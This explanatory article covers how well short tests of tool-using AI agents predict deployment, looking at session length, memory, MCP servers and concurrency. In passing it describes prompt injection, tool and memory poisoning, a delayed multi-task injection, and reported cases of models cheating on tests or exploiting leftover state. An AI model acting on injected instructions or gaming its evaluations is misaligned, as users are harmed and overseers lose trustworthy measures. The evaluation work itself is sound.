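# External validity of short tests of tool-using AI agents: long sessions, memory poisoning, real servers and concurrency

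## What short agent tests measure and what external validity means

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to change code, search the web and handle customer requests, and they test agents before release, mostly on short tasks. In a short test, the agent starts from a fresh state and takes a limited number of steps, and a fixed check then determines whether it passed. Deployed agents often work under different conditions. They may run for hours, keep notes from one day to the next, depend on servers that someone else maintains, and edit records that other agents are also editing. External validity is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds under other conditions, here those of deployment.

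### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a program around the model to carry out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model first calls a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model replies without a tool call. Calls and results are structured data, usually JSON, which engineers call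 the payload.

The program around the model is the harness. It runs the loop, parses the tool calls and controls what the model sees, so two agents with the same model inside can perform very differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any test of an agent as a test of model and harness together. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is separate software that sets up the tests, runs them and grades the results.)

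Every round of the loop makes the prompt longer, because Codex sends the whole history again each time. The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that one call to the model can hold, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a much shorter substitute once it passes some threshold, so that the run can continue. In early versions of Codex, the user had to trigger compaction by hand, and the substitute was a written summary. Codex now compacts the history automatically, and part of the substitute is encrypted, so a tester cannot simply read it to find out what it kept.

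A session is one continuous run with one running context, however many compactions happen along the way. Persistent memory is text or records that the agent writes in one session and can read in later ones. For coding projects that ran over several sessions, Anthropic had one agent break a product specification into a list of tasks, and a second agent build the features one at a time and leave structured files for the next session. Such a store is useful because it carries information into later sessions, and it is risky for the same reason. If someone gets false or hostile content into it, which is known as memory poisoning, that content can influence what the agent does days later.

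Some tools belong to the harness and others come from outside, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. According to the protocol's documentation, it can run on the same machine or as a remote service. The July 2026 version of the protocol is stateless, meaning that every request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Architecture*). But the data behind a server can still change between requests, as a shop's order database does with every order.

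The harness puts each tool's description into the prompt before the agent has called anything, so an attacker can put hostile instructions in the description itself, which is known as tool poisoning. Bolin also mentions that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, and that Codex does not sandbox the tools that MCP servers provide, so those servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

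### One short test, from reset to final check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of customer-service agents that researchers still use and audit. The models in the paper are long out of date, but the test's construction is typical. The retail half has 115 tasks set in an invented shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

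In one task, the customer is Mei Davis. The evaluation software loads the database in its starting state, and a second language model plays Mei, following an instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose.

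The agent has the shop's written policy and the tools. It can look Mei up by name and postcode, read her order, work out the two savings and discuss them with her. To succeed, it must then call `return_delivered_order_items` with the right order number, the item number of the bottle and her credit card, and make no other change to the database. The tools are short Python functions that always give the same result for the same call on the same data. The run ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the agent gets at most 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

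The software then compares the final database with the one correct final database and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two sums Mei asked about. The score is 1 if the database matches and both sums appear, and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent got there. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that this kind of final-state check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Yao and colleagues themselves described a pass as perhaps necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent that issues the return without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes.

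They also ran tasks repeatedly and reported pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, which falls quickly as *k* grows. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts gets three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 results, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. Pass^k improves on a single score, but it shows only how reliable the agent is under the test's conditions. Repeated attempts at the Mei Davis task share the same customer instruction and starting database, and only the sampled wording of the two models varies, so eight attempts cover no more conditions than one.

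### Three questions about a score

*Is the score correct for the test's own tasks?* Sometimes the grading is wrong. Chen (2026) reports a case with τ-bench in the single-author preprint *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The benchmark's scoring function works out the correct final database by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's final database. The score it returns is correct. But Chen's own evaluation harness scored each run again after the session had ended, and this second scoring graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work, so an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

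The archived labels recorded 4,194 database passes across 4,320 recorded runs of four agents on 30 retail tasks. When Chen re-executed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, 2,883 runs passed. Overall success, which also requires the right strings in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error affected some agents more than others, and correcting it moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third, below two Qwen models too close to rank against each other. This doesn't mean that published τ-bench scores are inflated, since the benchmark's own runner uses the first, correct value. The wrong ranking came from joining two pieces of software that each looked reasonable.

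A test can compute its score correctly and still not measure the ability it names. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, which requires that a positive result indicates success at the task (the issue in Chen's case). All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

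Another of their examples comes from τ-bench's airline tasks. In 19 of the 50 (38%), the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% the GPT-4o agent passed. The grader works as designed, but a pass on those tasks isn't evidence that the agent knows anything about airline tickets.

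External validity concerns only whether a result holds under other conditions. An agent may have a correctly computed score on a test that measures the named ability, and still do worse or better when conditions change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Following Campbell and Stanley (1963), they use "internal validity" for the step from score to capability, which covers both of the earlier questions, and "external validity" for the step from capability to deployment. One of their examples of the latter is the finding by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) that project maintainers would not merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

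Whether a flaw in a test threatens internal or external validity depends on what the score is meant to measure, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a test stops an agent early because its token budget runs out. If the score is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, the budget distorts the measurement, and the problem is one of internal validity. If it is meant to measure only this model with this harness and this budget, the score is internally valid, and the open question is whether it holds for a deployment with a larger budget. So it helps to write down what a score is meant to measure before arguing about its validity.

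Predictive validity, a related but narrower idea, is how well a test score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. Establishing it requires deployment data, whereas a tester can start investigating external validity before release by changing the test's conditions one at a time.

### Why a repaired test is not yet a representative one

Fixing the faults that Chen and the checklist uncovered mostly does not make a test more like deployment, and some of the repairs make it less like it.

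Two checks from Zhu and colleagues illustrate this. One requires a test's developers to clear all data and state left over from earlier tasks. The other requires them to freeze the environment at release and advises against depending on anything that keeps changing, such as live websites. Both address problems found in existing benchmarks. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory, where agents could read them. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because websites had changed since the benchmark was created, which understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

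Anthropic also recommends a clean environment for every trial, after seeing Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history of earlier trials. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives similar advice after auditing tasks in the AutoLab benchmark. It traces 19 of 24 exposed tasks to hidden state or the evaluation pipeline, and its main remedies include more isolation and no reuse of state between trials.

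These practices are right for getting a correct and meaningful score. But persistent memory consists of leftover state, and deployed agents normally face websites that change without notice. In OSWorld, website changes broke the *grader*, so freezing the sites is the correct repair. The repaired test contains no changing websites, however, so it does not measure whether the *agent* copes with them. A tester who cares about deployment has to put such conditions back deliberately, one at a time and with a grader that can handle them. One drawback of automated tests that Anthropic lists is that they can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

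### Failures seen and failures absent

A failure on a short test shows that the agent can fail in that way, but someone should first read the record of the run, because the fault may lie in the test. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and found that typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions caused four of the failures and the agent caused the other 36. Even when the agent is at fault, the test's failure rate may not match the rate in deployment, where the situation may be rarer or another part of the system may catch the mistake.

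The absence of a failure is much weaker evidence than a failure. Many failures can occur only when some precondition is met. An agent without memory cannot act on a poisoned memory entry, and an agent running alone cannot cause a lost update, in which one agent works from an old reading of a record and overwrites another agent's change. If a test never creates the precondition, the agent will pass whether or not it has the weakness, so the pass provides no evidence either way. There may still be good grounds to think the agent is safe there, but they have to come from elsewhere, such as an analysis of the mechanism or another experiment.

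The arithmetic is simple. Let *q* be the share of deployed runs in which some precondition occurs, *f*₀ the failure rate without it and *f*₁ the failure rate with it. The failure rate in deployment is then

(1 − *q*) · *f*₀ + *q* · *f*₁

and a short test that leaves the precondition out can estimate only *f*₀. Take an invented refund agent that passed 46 of 50 short tests, so that *f*₀ is about 8%. If one deployed run in ten meets the precondition, the overall failure rate could lie anywhere between 7.2% and 17.2%, even if the 8% is exactly right.

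More runs of the same test do not narrow that range. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on *f*₀ is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%, but in both cases *f*₁ could still be anything from zero to one.

The same reasoning applies when a test permits bad behavior but nobody observes any. Several agents in the AutoLab audit solved tasks honestly even though a shortcut to the score was available. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* counts this as evidence only about those runs. Another agent, or the same agent on another day, could still take the shortcut.

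## How to compare a test with the intended deployment

The simplest way to find out which preconditions a test leaves out is to write down how deployment will differ from the test on each condition. Eight conditions cover most of the differences: session length, compaction, memory, tool servers, payload faults, the number of agents, the users and the agent's permissions.

### Listing what the test held fixed

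The comparison lists each condition's value in the test, its value in deployment, and the failures that can occur only because the two values differ.

The value in the test should come from the configuration and the logs, because a written description can omit conditions that were present or list conditions that never arose. For example, a supposedly fresh environment may contain files from an earlier trial. A test may also simulate an outage of the payment server, but if no agent calls that server during the outage, the agents never encounter it. Counting the runs in which each condition actually occurred catches both mistakes.

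The range of deployment conditions matters more than the average, because a few very long sessions can produce failures that a typical session can't. Before release there are no logs, but the harness's settings (the maximum number of calls, whether memory is on, and how many agents may run at once) show the limits of those conditions.

The third entry takes the most thought because the tester has to describe the steps by which the difference would make the agent fail. "Has persistent memory" is too vague. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) separates four ways in which memory fails over 50 to 200 sessions. Details disappear when the memory system summarizes or rewrites its contents. Similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one. A fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. Maintenance, such as replacing the model that manages the memory, can remove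 things the agent knew. These failures occur under different conditions. A test whose memory holds three notes, one of them out of date, could show the agent using an old fact, but it will not show crowding out, which requires many similar entries.

A tester who cannot think of a mechanism should still keep the row. The difference may be harmless, but it could also matter in a way that nobody understands yet.

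### The refund agent, condition by condition

The hypothetical refund agent passed 46 of its 50 short tests and took no unsafe action in any of the 50. Its developers now want to run 20 copies of it on one orders database.

| Condition | Short test | Deployment | Failures that need the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | about 10 tool calls | up to 200 tool calls | The agent mixes up orders from different parts of a session |
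| Compaction | never | whenever the context fills up | A summary omits the rule that large refunds need approval |
| Memory | empty | persists between sessions | The agent follows an outdated policy, or a false note that a customer planted |
| Tool servers | simulated, always available | live | A refund goes through but the reply times out, and the agent sends it again |
| Payload faults | none | occasional | A price arrives in cents, and the agent reads it as dollars |
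| Number of agents | one | 20 on one database | Two agents refund the same order |
| Users | simulated; 10 of 50 dispute the policy | real; about half dispute it | None: the same failures occur at a different rate |
| Permissions | issue refunds | issue refunds and change addresses | The agent sends a replacement to a fraudster's address |

Several of these failures are unsafe actions that the test made impossible. For example, an agent can't change an address without a tool for it. Even for the unsafe actions that the test did allow, 50 runs with none can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that they occur in up to about 6% of runs.

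### Two kinds of gap

The row for users differs from the others because the test does contain customers who dispute the policy, but too few of them. Suppose the agent passed 39 of the 40 ordinary tasks and 7 of the 10 disputes. If half of the real customers dispute the policy, the two results should count equally, and the expected success rate falls from 92% to about 84% (0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 70%). This is a rate gap, meaning the failure can occur in the test but at a different rate than in deployment. More runs help with this kind of gap. With only ten disputes, the 95% interval around the 70% runs from about 40% to 89%, and another hundred disputes would narrow it a lot.

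The other seven rows contain precondition gaps, in which the state that a failure requires never arises in the test. Neither more runs nor reweighting helps with these, for a simple mathematical reason. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) describes deployment as a probability distribution over scenarios, *P*<sub>deploy</sub>, and argues that choosing which scenarios to test has become a bigger problem than choosing metrics. If *P*<sub>test</sub> is the matching distribution for the test, then reweighting multiplies the result of each run in scenario *s* by

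*P*<sub>deploy</sub>(*s*) / *P*<sub>test</sub>(*s*)

In a rate gap, *P*<sub>test</sub>(*s*) is positive and the ratio corrects for it. In a precondition gap it is zero, so there are no runs to multiply. (Reweighting also assumes that the runs of each type resemble their counterparts in deployment. If simulated customers give up an argument sooner than real ones, the 84% is too high as well.)

Experiments on people can also leave out part of the population they are meant to represent. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) discusses a program that gave cash grants to young adults in northern Uganda. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours among participants. Reweighting the participants by traits such as age, gender and education to resemble the region's population lowers the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed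 a screening. People who would never have applied had no chance of being in the sample, and neither reweighting nor more data on the participants' backgrounds can make up for that. The resulting bias depends on the share of people left out and on how differently they would have responded.

A test that estimates only *f*₀ understates the failure rate in deployment by *q* · (*f*₁ − *f*₀), where, as before, *q* is the share of deployed runs that meet the precondition, and *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the failure rates without and with it. A tester who doesn't know *f*₁ can still work out how high it could be before the overall failure rate became unacceptable. Suppose the refund company tolerates a failure rate of 10% and accepts the test's 8% as *f*₀. If one session in ten meets the precondition missing from the test, *f*₁ can reach 28% before the overall rate passes 10%. If half the sessions meet it,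 the limit is 12%.

*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common ways to handle such gaps in studies of people. Researchers can narrow the population they make claims about, but they no longer answer the original question. Or they can leave the troublesome variable out of the adjustment, which is only safe if the variable hardly matters. The paper proposes filling in the missing part with a simulation model instead. Agent developers have better options, since they can usually create the missing condition in a new test. They can also change the deployment to fit the test, for example by switching off memory or ending sessions earlier, though this makes the agent less useful.

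The distinction is less clear when a precondition is possible in the test but rare. If the refund agent's simulated payment server failed once in every 10,000 calls, a whole test of about 500 calls would have about a 95% chance of containing no failures. It's better to force the failure in half of the runs and reweight the results afterwards.

Some attacks also require two conditions at once. *AgentDojo* tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. When Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the agent choose its tools before it saw any untrusted data, attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But they point out that a user might give an agent several tasks without resetting its context. An injected instruction could then tell the agent to wait for a later task that makes the tools the attack needs available. AgentDojo did not yet include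 such sequences of tasks, so the 7.5% figure does not measure how often this attack would succeed.

### The same comparison for published benchmarks

Four published benchmarks show how the procedure works on tests that others designed. The first two are τ-bench and AgentDojo. The third, *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests how well agents use MCP servers. The fourth, from Zhang's *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), is a set of 100 scripts in which customers try to talk a service agent into concessions such as undeserved refunds.

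| Condition | τ-bench, retail | AgentDojo | MCP-AgentBench | Manipulative customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | at most 30 agent actions | tasks that need up to 18 tool calls | at most 30 agent actions | one reply |
| Compaction | none described | none described | none described | impossible |
| Memory between tasks | none | none | none | none |
| Tool servers | 15 Python functions on an invented database | 74 Python functions on simulated accounts | 33 working MCP servers with 188 tools | none |
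| Payload faults | none injected | hostile text in tool results | none injected | none |
| Number of agents | one | one | one | one |
| Users | a language model that plays a customer | one honest written request | one self-contained request | a customer who tries to cheat |
| Permissions | change, cancel, return and exchange orders | send money and messages, make bookings | whatever the chosen servers allow | reply only |

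The refund company could borrow Zhang's scripts to test manipulative customers and AgentDojo's method to test hostile tool results. But all four benchmarks run one agent at a time without memory of earlier tasks, so even perfect scores on all of them would leave memory and concurrency untested. Safety tests in general have a similar bias. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that most of the field works in sandboxed and constrained environments.

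The preconditions missing from MCP-AgentBench are partly the result of a deliberate choice. Guo and colleagues started with 369 candidate servers, and three people spent seven days reducing them to 33 that were easy to run, stable, text-based and stateless. "Stateless" here means that a server doesn't have to carry data over from one test query to the next, which is a stricter requirement than the self-contained requests of the current MCP standard. They excluded stateful servers because someone would have to set up the initial state, track changes and reset everything between queries, which makes results harder to reproduce. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it removes many of the servers that companies most want agents to use, such as an orders database, which is useful because it keeps a record of what the last agent did. Choosing stable servers also removes outages, so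 the scores describe performance on the 9% of candidates that were easiest to test.

An entry in the table can look realistic and still hide a gap. MCP-AgentBench uses real servers, but tool poisoning requires a hostile one. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to hostile servers. They report that all the servers ran locally and that they did not vary the type of connection. They argue that this should matter little, because the poisoned descriptions travel in the same messages over a network connection. Such an argument is weaker than an experiment, but much better than not mentioning the difference.

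Some differences in the table can also make an agent look worse in the test than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. A test that stops agents much earlier would probably understate what they can do in deployment. Kirgis and colleagues also concluded from the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks that the reported pass^5 understated the agent's ability by nearly 50%.

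### The case for short tests

Many teams test their agents mostly under real conditions. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the deployed agents had no benchmark set (a curated list of tasks with expected outputs). Their developers relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. These methods cover conditions that no test designer thought of, but they often reveal a failure only after it has reached a user. Short tests also have other advantages that live evaluation can't easily match.

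One advantage of a controlled test is that it makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. In a live environment, search results and tool responses vary from run to run, so a wrong answer may not be the model's fault. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concludes that a controlled comparison of models needs fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. Its example is BrowseComp, a test of web research whose results depend on the state of the web and the search service that day. A later version, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents instead.

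A tester can change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect. When Yao and colleagues deleted the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The agent apparently handled most retail requests by common sense but needed the rules for the more complicated airline requests. An A/B test could establish the same thing in a live service, but some real passengers would be served by an agent without the airline's rules.

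Repeatability also helps testers find faults in the test itself. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved, to see whether the instructions were ambiguous. A developer can also replay a failed task after a repair, which is impossible with a real customer's conversation.

Short tests are also cheap. At 2024 prices, one τ-bench retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, or about $70 for one attempt at all 115 tasks. The τ-bench paper gives a total of around $200, which doesn't follow from its own figures. The refund agent's 50 tasks use about 500 tool calls in total. The same number of calls would cover only two and a half sessions of the maximum length, so the developers would observe far fewer separate outcomes. Calls late in a long session also cost more, because the prompt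 has grown.

Finally, other people can run the same tasks on other models, months or years later, and compare the results. This is impossible if each result comes from a different company's customers.

### What a short-test score can still support

Short tests are still good at finding regressions, which are failures that a change to the agent introduces. Both versions face the same conditions, so the comparison is fair even if those conditions are unrepresentative. Suppose a new prompt reduces the refund agent's passes from 46 to 40, with six tasks switching from pass to fail and none switching back. If the two versions were equally good, all six switches would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so the six logs are worth reading. However, a test can find only the regressions that occur under its conditions. For example, a test that never triggers compaction can't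 show whether a change to the compaction instructions made the agent worse.

Comparisons between models also hold, but only under the conditions tested. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same hostile text in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing one ranking would barely help a buyer predict the other. GPT-4.1 followed the attacker's instructions in 54.9% of cases when they were in the tool's output and 6.8% when they were in its description. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rates were 8.8% and 74.6%.

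These are extreme cases. For the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the higher of the two attack rates by 1.4 percentage points. Some of the reversed pairs also had close scores, so their reversal matters little in practice. Still, a company that picked Gemini-3-Flash because of its 8.8% would have made a serious mistake if its agents connect to servers that outsiders control. Li and colleagues likewise found no evidence that four safety benchmarks agreed in how they ranked twelve models, though the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, so there was less reason to expect agreement. Only deployment data can show whether test rankings carry over to deployment.

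A short test can't establish a failure rate for deployment while precondition gaps remain. The refund company can't tell its customers that the agent handles 92% of requests correctly, or even 84%, since the reweighting corrected only for the mix of customers. It also can't say that the agent takes no unsafe actions. It can say that the agent passed 46 of 50 tasks of about ten calls each, working alone with empty memory and simulated tools. It should add that nobody has tested the agent with long sessions, stored memories, live servers or 19 other agents changing the same orders.

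## Testing whether agents still succeed in long sessions

The refund agent passed 92% of its short tests, which took about ten tool calls each. In deployment, a session can run to 200 calls. How often the agent would succeed in sessions that long depends on why it failed the other 8%, and the short tests don't show that.

### Two explanations of the same score

Suppose that every call carries the same small risk of a mistake, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent can't repair them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

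*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

A success rate of 92% over ten calls implies that *p*, the probability of getting through one call without a fatal mistake, is about 0.9917. That is about one fatal mistake in every 120 calls. At the same rate, the success rate over 200 calls would be 0.92²⁰, or about 19%.

The formula can also give the number of steps that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *q*. With ε as the error rate per step, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which credits the derivation to Sinha and colleagues, gives

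*n* = log(*q*) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(*q*) / ε

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the session length at which an agent has a given success rate. The refund agent's success rate would fall to 50% at about 83 calls. To keep its 92% success rate over 200 calls, it could make only one fatal mistake in about 2,400 calls.

If instead 8% of tasks are impossible for the agent, perhaps because they involve a rule it always misreads, and it never fails the rest, it would pass 92% of both the short tests and the tasks with 200 calls. Both causes could also be present. If each accounts for half of the failures, success over 200 calls is about 42%.

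Running each short task twice helps to show whether some tasks are impossible or every call is equally risky. If some tasks are impossible, the same tasks fail both times, and the agent passes both runs on 92% of tasks. If every call is equally risky, it passes both runs on only about 85%. But repeated short runs can't detect a risk that begins after the fiftieth call, so the tester also has to vary the length. Ten tasks of 200 calls would be enough to separate the two extremes, because the agent would pass about two if every call is equally risky and about nine if some tasks are impossible. Identifying a mixture of the two would take more runs.

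The 19% is too pessimistic if the agent catches some of its own mistakes. An agent that corrects nine out of ten mistakes has a tenth of the fatal error rate. The figure also applies only when one wrong step ruins the session. If the 200 calls serve 20 customers, the agent may get all 20 requests right in only 19% of sessions and still handle 92% of the requests correctly.

### METR's time horizons

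The best-known measurements of success against task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model around eight times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. A 12-hour horizon refers to human working time and doesn't show that an agent can run for 12 hours, because the agent may finish such a task much faster than a person, or take longer.

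For a company that needs reliability, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The original paper's dataset was too small to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

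In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute, and calculated that its 80% horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap between the two is wider, so he later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because each point on it comes from different tasks. If some tasks are risky and others are safe, average success falls quickly at first, as the risky ones fail, and then more slowly, even if the risk within every task is constant. Zhao proves that a mixture of such constant-risk tasks can produce any curve of METR's type in which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. A risk that rises within each task can also produce the same curve. The refund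 agent example has the same problem, but METR's curve uses real data and a much larger set of tasks.

In METR's published records, repeated runs of the same task agree with each other more often than a declining risk of failure would allow, at least for five frontier models in an earlier version of the suite. In the current version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's single-author preprint also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Settling the question would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

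METR's suite has also had too few long tasks for current models. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR's 12-hour horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

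Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies. METR considered none of these values reliable.

In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The human times for those very long tasks are estimates, so the longest time horizons will depend partly on how accurate the estimates are.

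### Ways to make a test longer

A tester can lengthen a test by using one longer task, by running separate tasks one after another in the same session, or by adding irrelevant text to a short task, but each method changes something besides length.

Longer tasks are usually harder too. Settling a wholesale customer's account with 40 linked orders takes more calls than refunding one bottle, but it also takes more planning and produces more results that the grader can reject. Testers can separate length from difficulty by building the same task in several sizes. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does this by setting a task's length with the number of hidden slots and its difficulty with the number of decoys, so a tester can change one without the other.

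A chain of separate tasks keeps the difficulty of each task constant, so the tester can compare the first request in a session with the twentieth. But earlier requests may change records that later ones use, and some requests may be harder than others wherever they appear. The requests should therefore involve different customers and come in random order. The tester should also score each request separately, because an agent that steadily passes 92% of requests would complete a chain of 20 without a failure only about 19% of the time, which could be mistaken for a decline during the session. A chain doesn't test whether the agent can follow a single plan for 200 calls.

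Adding irrelevant text makes the context longer without adding any steps. The effect will depend on the text, since old orders from the same customer are easier to confuse with the current order than a page of poetry is. It may also matter whether the text arrives over many turns or in a few very dense tool outputs. *AgentLongBench* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and finds that dense tool logs make reasoning substantially harder.

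*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, makes a related distinction between the number of steps in a task, the maximum context length of a model, and the long-term memory of a system. Any of these can vary without the others. For example, compaction can let a model with a short context work through a task of many steps. Persistent memory therefore needs separate experiments.

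Within one session, it helps to remember that a language model doesn't get tired. Each reply depends on the prompt that the harness sends, apart from random sampling. Two hundred earlier calls can affect the next one only through what they left in the prompt or through what they changed in the outside world. The refund company can therefore separate the causes by placing the same request after four different histories:

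| Version | What comes before the scored request | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | the baseline |
| B | 19 requests that the agent handled itself | against A: the total effect of a long session |
| C | an equally long record of 19 requests handled correctly | against A: the effect of a longer context |
| D | the same as B, then a forced compaction | against B: the effect of compaction |

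The difference between B and C is roughly the effect of having the agent's own mistakes in its history. B and C need a context window large enough that compaction doesn't start automatically. D should branch from the same sessions as B, so that B and D differ only in the compaction. Some of the scored requests should depend on an instruction from the beginning of the session, because a summary can omit that instruction.

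This experiment needs many more runs than choosing between 19% and 92% did. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 80%, the company would need about 130 independent runs of each version, which is about 26,000 tool calls for version B alone. Replaying one recorded session up to the scored request would require fewer new tool calls, but runs that share a history aren't independent.

### Step count against context length

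In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks with exact answers. In one task, the model updates several account balances and then reports one of them. In another, it applies a series of edits to a short string. In a third, it follows a variable through a series of assignments. The number of operations ranged from 2 to 32.

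Each problem came in three forms. In the natural form, the model received one operation per turn, along with the full history. In the compressed form, it received the same operations over the same number of turns, but with only a carried-over state and the recent history. In the padded form, it received all the operations in a single turn. Mittal found that each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural form, 0.50 in the compressed form and 0.67 in the padded form (logit slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). The difference between the natural and padded forms could easily be due to chance.

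Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that context length does not. The padded result supports the first claim, since success fell at about the same rate whether the operations came in one turn or many. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. The compressed form shortens the context, but it also removes the model's own earlier working, which the model may have needed. A direct test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations constant, and none of the three forms does this. The 32 short operations also fill only a small part of a modern context window, so a problem that appears at 500,000 tokens would not show up here. The study is a good reason to test the effect before cutting an agent's history, but it doesn't show that long contexts are harmless.

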